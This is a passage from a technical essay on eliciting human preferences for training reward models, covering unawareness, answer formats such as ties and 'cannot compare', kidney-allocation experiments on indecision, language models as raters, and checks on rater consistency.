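where each $s$ is a possible future taste and $u_s$ is the utility function that goes with it. Suppose she is planning a free afternoon. If she turns out to feel energetic, a walk is worth 3 and a museum 1. If she turns out to be tired, the walk is worth 0 and the museum 2. The walk alone is worth 3 + 0 = 3, and the museum alone is worth 1 + 2 = 3, but a menu with both is worth 3 + 2 = 5. The participants who paid to postpone a choice between lotteries in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment were, in effect, paying for the larger menu.

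In 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini used menus to study unforeseen contingencies, which are events that a person cannot list in advance. Blume and colleagues describe the result as a "subjective state space", in which each state is a ranking of the menu's items that the person might later hold. An observer can infer these states from her choices among menus without asking her to name the events behind them.

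In this theory, a person has complete preferences over menus, although she hasn't settled how she will rank the items on them. She may, for example, expect to change her mind about walks and museums for reasons she can't foresee. But somebody must still write the menus, and the theory provides no ranking for an activity that isn't on any of them.

### Options the rater has never thought of

Someone who is sure that a thing won't happen and someone who has never thought of it can behave alike, since neither takes precautions. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, shows how to tell them apart by their preferences. An event is "null" for a rater if changing what the options yield in that event never affects how she ranks them. For a rater who is certain that there is no carbon monoxide leak, a leak is null, but what the options yield when there is no leak still affects her ranking.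 For a rater who is unaware of leaks, both events are null, because she doesn't divide the world into cases with and without a leak.

| Rater | Results in a leak affect her ranking | Results without a leak affect her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether there is a leak | yes | yes |
| Sure there is no leak | no | yes |
| Sure there is a leak | yes | no |
| Unaware of leaks | no | no |

Schipper calls completeness a strong assumption but makes it anyway, so even an unaware rater in this theory ranks every pair of acts. A rater can therefore rank every answer in front of her without hesitation while being unaware of the most important consideration.

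The definition is hard to turn into a test. To find out whether a rater cares about what happens in a leak, an experimenter has to offer her options that mention leaks, which makes her aware of them. Schipper describes a similar case, in which a buyer reads the fine print of a contract and notices risks she had not thought of. Comparison questions can have the same effect on raters. A rater who has read an answer about carbon monoxide may mark down every later answer that leaves it out, so her earlier and later judgements may not belong to the same ranking.

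Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose axioms for what carries over when a person becomes aware of something new. They give her a separate preference relation for each level of awareness, each with its own set of options, and use the axioms to link them. Her ranking of lotteries over the consequences she already knew stays the same, and so do the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already took seriously. Suppose the rater gives muscle tension a 60 per cent probability of causing the headache, lack of sleep 30 and painkillers 10. She then learns about carbon monoxide and gives it 10 per cent. The other three fall to 54, 27 and 9, which keeps them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which a person rules possibilities out and shares their probability proportionally among the rest.

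The proportional rule can fail. Suppose the rater suspected tension only because the headache comes on at home every evening. A leak would also explain that, so the 10 per cent assigned to a leak should be taken mainly from tension's share.

Even if the rule holds, it does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get or how bad the new consequence is, so the old preferences only partly predict the new ones. A rater may have been indifferent between two answers that differ only in whether they tell the reader to rest indoors or outdoors. Once she has a leak in mind, she prefers the answer that says outdoors.

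Existing rankings of actions can also reverse. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the disease but didn't know that the bowls helped spread it. Anyone who preferred using the bowls would reverse that preference after learning of the link, but her ranking of outcomes, with healthy patients above sick ones, would not change.

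In *Reverse Bayesianism*, people believe at every stage that they know all the possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, drop this assumption and add a consequence called "none of the above". They define a state by what each action would lead to. With two actions and two known consequences there are 2 × 2 = 4 states, and the extra consequence raises this to 3 × 3 = 9. An act must assign a known consequence to each state, because nobody can settle a bet whose prize has no description. That gives $2^9 = 512$ acts. If people discover a third consequence, there are 4 × 4 = 16 states and $3^{16} = 43{,}046{,}721$ acts. Even a complete ranking of the 512 acts would not settle most comparisons among the 43 million.

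An extension of the model allows acts that yield outcomes the decision-maker has not yet conceived of, and gives the unknown a utility of its own. A low utility represents fear of the unknown, and a high utility represents excitement about it. A patient can therefore prefer a familiar drug to one that might have unheard-of effects, but that preference expresses an attitude to unknown effects in general and does not rank them against each other.

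### Ranking descriptions instead of outcomes

Blume and colleagues start with preferences among descriptions of actions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and then construct states and outcomes that would make sense of those preferences. People can combine the descriptions with conditions, as in "if the broker recommends IBM, buy it, and otherwise buy Google". Standard theory instead starts with a list of states and outcomes, which people facing a decision seldom have. Starting with descriptions suits the comparison of chatbot answers well, because a rater sees a text and not its consequences.

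The theory doesn't require a person to rank every pair of options. When she leaves some pairs unranked, Blume and colleagues consider every complete ranking that agrees with the preferences she does have and satisfies their axioms. They treat a gap as her uncertainty about which of these rankings is hers. If she later forms a preference between two options, she discards the rankings that contradict it.

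But a ranking of descriptions may depend on the wording. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment by McNeil and others on treatments for lung cancer, in which people chose between surgery and radiation. Radiation was preferred by 18 per cent of people when the figures showed how many patients out of 100 survived each treatment, and by 44 per cent when equivalent figures showed how many died. The theory allows for this, because a person need not connect "90 live" with "10 die". Blume and colleagues count that as an advantage in a theory of how people choose, and take no position on whether people ought to choose that way. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which treatment patients would stand by, because the answer depends on the wording.

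Descriptions can also be vague. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) extend the theory to actions described by their effects, so they have to decide what an action means when many situations fit its description. "Get some exercise" could mean a stroll or a marathon. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) models a person who ranks each description by the worst thing it could mean. This is sensible for a contract with an opponent who will exploit every loophole, but it is far too cautious for everyday advice, since the worst form of exercise might kill someone with a weak heart.

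Blume and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't explain how a person learns new concepts. Their theory uses a fixed language, so it can describe a rater who has never considered some combination of familiar ideas, but not one who lacks a word she needs.

### Preferences that hold in familiar situations

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes that people have only partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison between two situations in a simplified mental model that varies one thing and leaves everything else as usual. On this view, people have no full ranking of possible futures to report, so somebody would have to construct one from many partial preferences.

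A rater may prefer calm answers to alarming ones while thinking only of cases where both answers are true and neither endangers the reader. Her preference is real, but it doesn't apply to a calm answer that tells someone in a room full of carbon monoxide to lie down for an hour. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes the same danger for AI systems. As a system becomes more capable, its model of the world changes, and goals defined in terms of the old model can go badly wrong in the new one.

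*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic response to the proposal, objects that much of the difficulty may lie in the first step. It is easy to record that a rater said "I prefer calm answers", but much harder to find out which model she had in mind when she said it, and without that model nobody can tell where the preference stops applying.

A further objection is that familiar cases don't determine how to extend a preference to unfamiliar ones. The discussion that follows the same essay gives the example of someone who wants to stay healthy. Today, she would make much the same choices if she wanted instead to keep all her organs as they are. If technology could replace organs with better machines, she might accept the replacement if she wanted to stay healthy, but would refuse it if she wanted to keep her organs as they are.

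One commenter replies that a system could list the plausible ways of extending someone's preferences, find cases where these give different answers, and ask her about those. That would work if she had stable views on strange cases, but the counter-argument in the discussion is that people give contradictory answers about situations far from their experience, usually after too little thought. Such questions could help with an option she has never considered but would understand from a description. If understanding an option requires new concepts, she would first have to learn them, and her answer might depend on how she was taught.

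### How far an old ranking determines a new one

The number of possible extensions shows how little an old ranking settles by itself. The rater in the headache example ranks A+ above A and A above C. Suppose three new answers arrive, D, E and F. Six answers have $6! = 720$ strict rankings, meaning rankings without ties. The three old answers can appear in $3! = 6$ orders, each in an equal share of the 720, so the number that keep her order is

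$$\frac{6!}{3!} = \frac{720}{6} = 120$$

Adding the new answers one at a time gives the same result. D can go in any of 4 places among the old three, E then has 5 places and F has 6, so 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 rankings agree with everything she has told us. A comparison between two of the new answers would halve that number, and learning that she puts D above A+ would reduce it from 120 to 30. The count also assumes that her old order still holds. If one of the new answers changes her mind about A+, A and C, as the news about mosquitoes would have done for the bowls, all 720 rankings are possible again.

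To narrow the choice without more comparisons, we need assumptions about why she ranks answers as she does. Suppose she cares only about thoroughness and ease of reading, and the answers score as follows.

| Answer | Thoroughness | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 8 | 4 |
| A | 8 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 7 |
| F | 2 | 3 |

If more of either quality is always better, five of the answers can be ranked in only one order, from best to worst: D, A+, A, F, C. E must rank above F and C, but it is less thorough and easier to read than D, A+ and A, so it can come first, second, third or fourth. That leaves 4 possible rankings out of 120.

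Suppose she also uses a weighted score as before, with the same weight $w$ on thoroughness for every answer. Then D ranks above E if $w$ is more than 1/3, A+ ranks above E if $w$ is more than 1/2, and A ranks above E if $w$ is more than 4/7. Each assumption reduces the number of possible rankings.

| What we assume | Strict rankings left |
|---|---|
| Her old order of A+, A and C | 120 |
| Only the two qualities matter, and more of either is better | 4 |
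| A fixed weight between 0.52 and 0.7 | 2 |
| A fixed weight between 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 |

Almost all of the reduction comes from assuming that only two qualities matter and that more of each is better. Her three old answers do not strongly support that assumption, since they are also consistent with a rater who simply likes long texts.

Fixed weights can fail even without a new quality. If the reader may be breathing carbon monoxide, an answer he can understand in seconds is worth more than a thorough one. If the rater therefore lowered the weight on thoroughness from 0.7 to 0.2, E would move from fourth place to first.

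A new quality causes a more serious problem. Suppose answer G asks the reader to upload his medical records. It scores 9 for thoroughness and 6 for ease of reading, but it reduces his privacy, which none of the other six answers does. Let $v$ be the amount the rater would take off G's score for this loss. With $w = 0.7$, G scores $8.1 - v$, while D scores 7.8 and C scores 1.3. G comes first if $v$ is below 0.3 and last if $v$ is above 6.8, and values in between can put it anywhere else in the ranking.

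Her earlier comparisons contain no information about $v$. None of the six answers reduces the reader's privacy, so $v$ cancels out whenever she compares two of them, and more comparisons among the six would not help. A trained network would still give G a score. If all the compared options were alike on some quality, the data contain no information about how much that quality matters. A developer can list such qualities before relying on the scores, but the list will leave out any that nobody has thought of.

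## Writing the question: forced choices, ties and "cannot compare"

After choosing a set of options, a developer must decide which answers raters may give. If the form has only two buttons, the rater in the headache example can't report that she is unable to rank A against B. A third button, "cannot compare", lets her report this, although the developer may still discard that answer.

### What each format can record

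| Format | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | which option she picked | whether she preferred it |
| Graded preference | a direction and a rough strength | whether "slightly better" means a small difference or a doubtful one |
| Tie | that she puts neither option first | whether she holds them equal, if the form has no "cannot compare" |
| Both bad | that both fall short of some standard | which of them is better |
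| Cannot compare | that she has no ranking to give | why she has none |
| Skip | that she gave no answer | whether she was torn, confused or tired |
| Ranking a list | an order of all the options | which pairs she actually weighed |

Some forms offer "tie" as the only alternative to choosing A or B. A rater who can't rank the two then has to tick "tie", which the developer may read as a judgment that they are equal. A separate "cannot compare" box avoids this confusion.

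A rater who ticks "both bad" is judging the options against a standard, which is compatible with any ranking of the two. Telling someone to ignore a headache that came on after a blow to the head is bad advice, and telling them to take a triple dose of painkillers for it is probably worse. A rater who ticks "both bad" can't record that difference. Asking her which answer is better, and then whether either is good enough, would record both judgments.

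Graded answers let a rater without a real preference choose "slightly better", but she may tick the same box for a small difference she is sure of. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, offered five answers from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50 per cent if they had picked a side at random. The "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

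### What datasets keep

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) already distinguished ties from pairs that raters could not compare. Raters watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers stored a preference as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each, and they left the incomparable pairs out of the database.

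Recent datasets often discard ties as well. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collects 6,858 comparisons in which people voted between two websites built for them by anonymous models, and its filters remove every tie. For *MER 2026* (2026), a benchmark on recognising emotions in video, three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs of descriptions and could call a pair tied. The organisers first removed the 620 pairs on which the annotators disagreed, then removed the one remaining tie, which left 379 pairs. A filter that doesn't appear to target indecision can therefore remove most of the hard comparisons.

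Other forms have more categories but divide them differently. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) list "Tie" and "Both Fail" separately. A human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a tie as two responses that are equally good by the stated criterion, and merges "both bad" with "cannot judge". Anyone who later uses that merged label won't know whether to count both responses as failures or set the pair aside.

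Ties are useful for training a reward model, which has to learn how close two answers are as well as which is better. A tie is direct evidence of that closeness, and discarding it throws away a judgement that a rater spent time making. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues that including ties can only lower the information in each judgement. That is right for the case it considers, a contest between two models in which people pick the better response, because a tie favours neither model and the only unknown is which of them wins more of the decisive votes.

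Drago and colleagues point out that a rater may call two options "incomparable" because she sees a real conflict between them or because the question is ambiguous or incomplete. An ambiguous question needs rewriting, whereas a report of conflict is a finding about the rater's values. Developers who discard incomparable pairs usually throw out both kinds without checking which is which.

### What indecision can mean

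*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) collects explanations for indecision from psychology, philosophy and economics. People may find two options too close to separate. They may dislike both, or like both so much that giving one up is painful. Each option may be better in some respect. In moral cases, people also say they don't want to "play god" and would rather leave the decision to someone or something else.

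Several of these explanations can be written as formulas. In each model the rater has a utility function $u$, and gives a score to each of her three possible replies: $S_A$ for choosing A, $S_B$ for choosing B and $S_0$ for staying undecided. She adds random noise to each score and gives the reply with the highest total. For the usual choice of noise, the probability of reply $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

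The models differ only in their scores. Swapping A and B in the formula for $S_A$ gives $S_B$. The number $\lambda$ is the rater's threshold, and $u_n$ is her utility for a single attribute, such as thoroughness.

| Cause of indecision | $S_A$ | $S_0$ | Without noise, she is undecided when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | $u(A) - u(B)$ | $\lambda$ | the gap in utility is below $\lambda$ |
| Far apart | $u(A) - u(B)$ | $2\lvert u(A) - u(B)\rvert - \lambda$ | the gap is above $\lambda$ |
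| Both bad | $u(A)$ | $\lambda$ | both utilities are below $\lambda$ |
| Both good | $u(A) - u(B)$ | $\max\{u(A), u(B)\} - \lambda$ | both utilities are above $\lambda$ |
| Conflict | $\min_n \big(u_n(A) - u_n(B)\big)$ | $\lambda$ | neither option leads by $\lambda$ on every attribute |

The "far apart" model is odd, since a large gap ought to make the choice easy, and McElfresh and colleagues say that they include it for completeness. (The "both good" scores come from the paper's appendix, because those in its main text don't match the rule it states.)

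In the headache example, A scored 8 for thoroughness and 3 for ease of reading, and B scored 4 and 8. Suppose one rater adds the two scores and is undecided when the totals are nearly equal, with $\lambda = 1.5$. The totals are 11 for A and 12 for B, so $S_A = -1$, $S_B = 1$ and $S_0 = 1.5$. She is undecided 59 per cent of the time, and chooses B 36 per cent of the time and A 5 per cent. Another rater follows the conflict rule with $\lambda = 0$. She is nearly always undecided, because A trails by 5 on ease of reading and B trails by 4 on thoroughness.

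Suppose someone improves A so that it scores 10 for thoroughness and 4 for ease. The rater who adds the scores now chooses A 62 per cent of the time, because its total is 2 points higher. The rater who follows the conflict rule remains undecided 98 per cent of the time, because A still trails by 4 on ease. Both raters gave the same reply to the original pair, so we could not have predicted this difference from that reply.

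The same models can describe forced answers. McElfresh and colleagues assume that an undecided rater who has to choose does one of two things. With probability $q$ she thinks again until she reaches a decision, and otherwise she tosses a coin. Her chance of choosing A is then

$$P_{\text{forced}}(A) = P(A) + P(0)\left[q\,\frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)} + \frac{1-q}{2}\right]$$

If $q = 1$, forced answers divide between the options exactly as voluntary ones do, so dropping undecided answers gives the same shares as forcing a choice. If $q = 0$, counting each undecided answer as half a vote for each option gives the forced shares. The assumption makes a large difference for the rater who adds the two numbers, whose chance of choosing the original A would be 12 per cent with $q = 1$ and 34 per cent with $q = 0$.

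### The kidney experiments

McElfresh and colleagues tested both assumptions by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group of 62 people answered 15 questions and could flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Another group of 60 answered the same questions but had to pick. The table shows the totals and the results for two questions on which many people flipped a coin. The "majority patient" is the one who received more votes.

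| | Votes when a coin flip was allowed (majority, minority, flip) | Majority share, flips dropped | Majority share, flips split | Majority share when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 questions | 581, 74, 275 | 88.7% | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| Question 1 | 31, 5, 26 | 86.1% | 71.0% | 63.3% |
| Question 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 81.5% | 63.7% | 90.0% |

Dropping the flips makes the majority larger than it was under forced choice, and splitting them makes it smaller. Statistical tests reject both assumptions ($p < 0.01$), but they seem to treat every vote as independent even though each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

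If the two groups had similar views, an average of about 71 per cent of the undecided votes would have gone to the majority patient under a forced choice, but nearly all would have on question 10 and only about a third on question 1. On both questions the forced share lies outside the range between dropping the undecided votes and splitting them, so no value of $q$ can produce it. With about 60 people per group, chance could explain either result on its own. Still, it would be risky to apply one correction to every question.

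The same patient had the majority in both groups on all 15 questions, so a developer who only wanted to know the winner could have forced the choice and got the same answer. But the format did change the margins, which a reward model learns from.

In one comparison, two patients who need a kidney are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. They apparently noticed the difference but didn't think it should decide who gets a kidney. A model trained on the forced answers would give a great deal of weight to one drink a week.

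But choosing a coin flip is not quite the same as answering "cannot compare". The form used one label for everyone who chose the coin flip, and their reasons may have differed. Some may have thought a lottery was the fairest way to treat two patients with similar claims, which is a definite view about procedure. Others may have wanted to avoid responsibility.

In a larger study, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients, and only one group had the coin-flip option. McElfresh and colleagues set aside the 26 people in that group who never flipped the coin, then fitted each model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half. The "nearly equal" model predicted best for 29 of the 106 people, "both good" for 22, "far apart" for 11 and "both bad" for 8. A small neural network did best for 30, but its median performance was worse than guessing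 evenly among the three replies. Simpler baselines did best for the other 6.

The conflict model was not the best fit for any rater. This doesn't show that conflict is rare, because the model's rule is very strict. A rater who refused to choose unless one patient was better on age, drinking and dependents would be undecided on well over half of random pairs. With only 20 answers per person, the exact counts deserve little weight, but they are evidence against the common assumption that people are undecided only when options are nearly equal.

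The fitted values were similar in both groups. People generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents, whether or not they could flip a coin. Forcing a choice seems to have preserved the broad direction of their values but lost the information about where they hesitated.

### What forced answers cost

How much does that loss matter to a system that learns from the answers? Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study this with a model in which a person has several priorities that may disagree. In its simplest form, each priority concerns one feature of the options. Let $x_j(A)$ be A's score on feature $j$, between 0 and 1, and let $\omega_j$ be the weight of that feature, with the weights adding up to 1. The evidence for each option is

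$$s_A = \sum_j \omega_j \max\{0,\, x_j(A) - x_j(B)\}, \qquad s_B = \sum_j \omega_j \max\{0,\, x_j(B) - x_j(A)\}$$

A reward model would use only the difference $s_A - s_B$, but Flanigan and Si also use the total, $s_A + s_B$. If the total is below a threshold $\tau_r$, the person is indifferent, because little is at stake. If the total is large enough but the difference is less than a fraction $\tau_\kappa$ of the total, she is in conflict. Otherwise she prefers the option with more evidence.

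Divide the headache scores by 10, give both qualities a weight of 1/2 and set both thresholds to 0.25.

| Pair | Evidence for each option | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.40 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | prefers A |
| A and B | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | conflict |
| A+ and A | 0.05 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | indifferent |

The differences for A and B and for A+ and A are equally small, but the totals separate a hard choice from a trivial one. (The model's "indifferent" means that too little is at stake, which is looser than holding two options exactly equal. The rater in the headache example does prefer A+ to A, and the model would agree if $\tau_r$ were below 0.05.)

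Interviews suggest that such conflicts are common. Flanigan and Si read transcripts of 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, in which each person talked through three choices. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the interviews, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count includes ordinary hedging, so it probably overstates how many people were unable to choose.

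To measure how much forced answers harm preference learning, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates with five features. They drew 40 sets of true weights at random and had a learner estimate each set from forced comparisons. The learner assumed the Bradley-Terry model. When the simulated person had a clear preference, she answered according to that model. When she was indifferent or in conflict, she used some other rule to pick an answer.

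| How she picks an answer when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is how far the candidate that the learned weights select from a group of five falls short of the best one available, as a share of the typical gap between best and worst. The worst-case loss is the loss on the group of candidates for which the learned weights make the worst selection. Under every rule, the average loss is small but the worst-case loss is large. The learned weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error.

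Forced answers do little harm when a system makes many ordinary choices and only the average result matters. They do much more harm when somebody reads the weights as a statement of what a person values, or when a single bad decision is serious. The errors can also be systematic. When simulated people chose by their most important feature, the learner gave that feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, and more answers from the same people wouldn't correct this.

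### What reported indecision adds

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say that they were undecided. This removes the distortion and speeds up learning, because an undecided answer narrows the trade-off to a small range. Suppose we already know that only thoroughness and ease of reading matter, and we need to estimate the weight $w$ on thoroughness. Without noise, a forced choice between A and B shows only whether $w$ is above or below 5/9 (about 0.56), which leaves a range at least 0.44 wide. If the rater may also say she is undecided, then with the thresholds above she picks B when $w$ is below 0.43, picks A when it is above 0.68, and says she is undecided in between. An undecided answer therefore leaves a range only 0.25 wide.

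With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner that used reports of indecision got the total error in the weights (at most 2) below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A learner that used forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A learner that dropped the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. It may never find the right weights, because the questions with dropped answers aren't a random sample.

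The saving would matter because people who have answered 25 questions may well refuse to answer another 75. The average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent with reports of indecision, 1.2 per cent with ideal forced answers and 1.8 per cent when the learner dropped the undecided answers. Forced answers did better only in the setting with the most indecision, where they had the unlikely advantage that undecided people still answered in a well-behaved way.

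Letting people mark indifference and conflict separately, instead of giving them a single "undecided" box, made almost no difference to the learner. A developer who only wants to estimate weights can therefore use the single box. The distinction still matters if someone later has to choose between the two options, because a small improvement to one of them settles a tie but may not settle a conflict.

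Flanigan and Si acknowledge that two assumptions favour these results. Their simulated people report indecision honestly, but real raters may use the box to save effort. The learner also chose each question to be as informative as possible, and random questions might produce fewer useful reports of indecision. Raters could be given a reason to use the box sparingly with Nielsen and Rigotti's method, in which an algorithm learns from people's answers and chooses for them.

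Better answer options can't fix every gap. Flanigan and Si also consider priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose there are two kidneys and two patients, and a person cares mostly about giving each patient one. She can't say who should get the first kidney without knowing where the second will go. If one patient is her relative and she also cares slightly about family, her answers to separate questions will show only that preference, and a model trained on them will give her relative both kidneys. That is nearly the worst outcome by her own standards, and no number of questions about single kidneys would reveal the mistake. She would have to compare whole allocations or state the priority in words.

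### Ranking a whole list

Instead of showing pairs, a developer can ask a rater to rank a whole list, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Unless the form allows ties or unranked items, ranking nine responses forces the rater to choose a winner in all 36 pairs.

A rater can produce the list without comparing all 36 pairs. Nine items have $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, and each comparison at best halves the number left, so any method needs at least 19 comparisons in the worst case. The order of the other pairs follows by transitivity. A list can't contain a cycle, so the data will look transitive even if the rater would have been inconsistent when judging the pairs one at a time.

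A hurried rater may do much less. Suppose she picks out three good responses, weighs them against each other and puts the other six below them in whatever order they happen to be in. The 36 pairs then come from very different amounts of thought:

- She weighed 3 pairs, those among the top three.
- Another 18 pairs set one of the top three against one of the other six. She dismissed the six at a glance, which may be good enough if they are clearly worse.
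- The remaining 15 pairs are among the bottom six, and she never considered them.

If the developer turns the list into pairs and treats them alike, 42 per cent of the training data from this prompt is arbitrary, and the list doesn't show which part. A form could let the rater rank the responses she has considered and leave the rest in a group marked "worse than these", which would keep 21 pairs and drop the 15 arbitrary ones. Developers who already have full lists can show raters some pairs from the bottom of each list again, one pair at a time, and check whether the answers agree with the list as often as they do for pairs from the top.

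### AI raters

Language models now do some of this work instead of people, and researchers often give them only two answers to choose from. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has models compare every pair of items in several datasets. It presents each pair in both orders, with four wordings, and requires a choice each time. A model that changes its answer when the order changes has no stable preference between the two items, but the format can't show whether the items are nearly equal or in conflict.

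A tie or "cannot compare" option helps only if the model uses it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 14 kidney-allocation choices based on the earlier experiments. When offered a coin flip, the models seldom chose it, even on pairs where people often did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did.

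The wording of the coin-flip option might have kept models from choosing it, so Dickerson and colleagues replaced it with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Some models responded to the change, but indecision stayed rare. When they had to choose, the models were also more uniform than people. People picked the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent for the eight models with reported figures. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

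Training on human answers made models flip a coin more often, but usually not in the cases where people did. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions from the larger kidney study. All four began to flip coins, which none had done before training. But more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had. In the first kidney study, people flipped about 30 per cent of the time. If the rate was similar here, about 70 per cent of random flips would have fallen where the person had chosen a patient, so the trained models may have been little better than chance.

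Part of the failure was probably unavoidable. The models' inputs described the two patients but not the person whose answer was being predicted, and people differ in how readily they flip a coin. A developer who wants to know where a particular group of raters can't decide still has to ask those raters.

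## Checking whether raters had a preference to report

A rater with no view on two answers can still pick one, and some will do so even if the form has a "cannot compare" button. A developer can't tell from a single pick whether the rater had no view or thought hard and cared about the result, but can learn a good deal by asking the same person again, in the same or different words.

### Answers without a settled preference

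Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no view on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after comparing people's answers to the same political questions at different times. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF. They report that on several issues Converse found a low correlation between earlier and later answers, as if many people had answered at random. People who have no view may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

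Comparisons of chatbot answers can be unstable too. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same response only 68 per cent of the time when they judged the pairs again. Suppose a share $s$ of their answers came from fixed preferences and the rest from coin tosses. The chance that two answers agree is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

which equals 0.68 when $s$ is 0.36. On this reading, nearly two thirds of the answers were non-attitudes. But the result would be the same if people leaned one way on every pair and picked the favoured response 80 per cent of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Asking a third time wouldn't help, since both explanations predict that all three answers agree 52 per cent of the time. They differ only from the fourth answer on. Coin tossing predicts a two-two split on 24 per cent of pairs, and a steady lean predicts one on 15 per cent.

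A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on whatever the question draws attention to. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking in mind and form their preferences when asked. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one option over another and then assign a higher value to the one they rejected.

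A 1988 study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, which Cailloux and Destercke describe, shows how large the effect can be. The researchers asked 104 people to choose between a complete clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Another 170 answered a "matching" question, which left out one figure and asked what it would have to be for the two programmes to be equally good. Someone who says that a partial clean-up costing $400,000 would be as good as the complete one must prefer the partial programme on offer, because it costs less than that.

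When people chose, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up, but only 12 per cent of the matching answers implied the same preference. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to give the more prominent consideration, here the pollution, more weight when choosing than when matching.

Cailloux and Destercke distinguish such a shift from random wavering. If people only wavered, a complete ranking with some noise added might still describe them well. A single ranking is harder to defend when answers move in a predictable direction with the form of the question. Some sceptics set out to show that flaws in the experiments caused these reversals but eventually accepted that the effect was real.

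### Four ways to check an answer

Someone with a genuine preference should give much the same answer to questions that are the same in substance. Ghafouri and colleagues derive four checks from this principle, applied here to the headache example.

| Check | Example | What a failure suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | She compares A and B again after a week | A non-attitude | She has changed her mind |
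| Reword it | "Which is more helpful?" becomes "Which assists the reader better?" | A constructed preference | The new words mean something different to her |
| Swap the order | B appears before A | She is saving effort, for instance by taking the first option | Reading one answer changed how she judged the other |
| Compare related items | Other pairs also set thoroughness against ease of reading | She has no settled view of the trade-off | The items don't test the same trade-off |

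Rewording a question takes the most care. Adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy would change its meaning, so a rater could reasonably answer differently.

Each check gives a rater a score. If she rates $n$ items twice, giving item $i$ the ratings $r_i$ and $r_i'$, her consistency over time is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i - r_i'| \leq \tau\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two ratings differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$, such as 15 points out of 100, and 0 otherwise. For forced choices, the score is the share of answers that match, and a rater who answers by coin toss will average 0.5.

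Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that she doesn't just remember her answer. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but that is too few to judge an individual reliably. Suppose a developer keeps only raters who give the same answer both times on at least 14 of 20 repeated forced choices. A rater who tossed a coin for every answer would pass about 6 per cent of the time. But a rater who picks her favoured option 80 per cent of the time would fail about 47 per cent of the time, even though her answers contain useful information. Repeats are more useful for assessing a whole dataset, because a developer can pool thousands of them.

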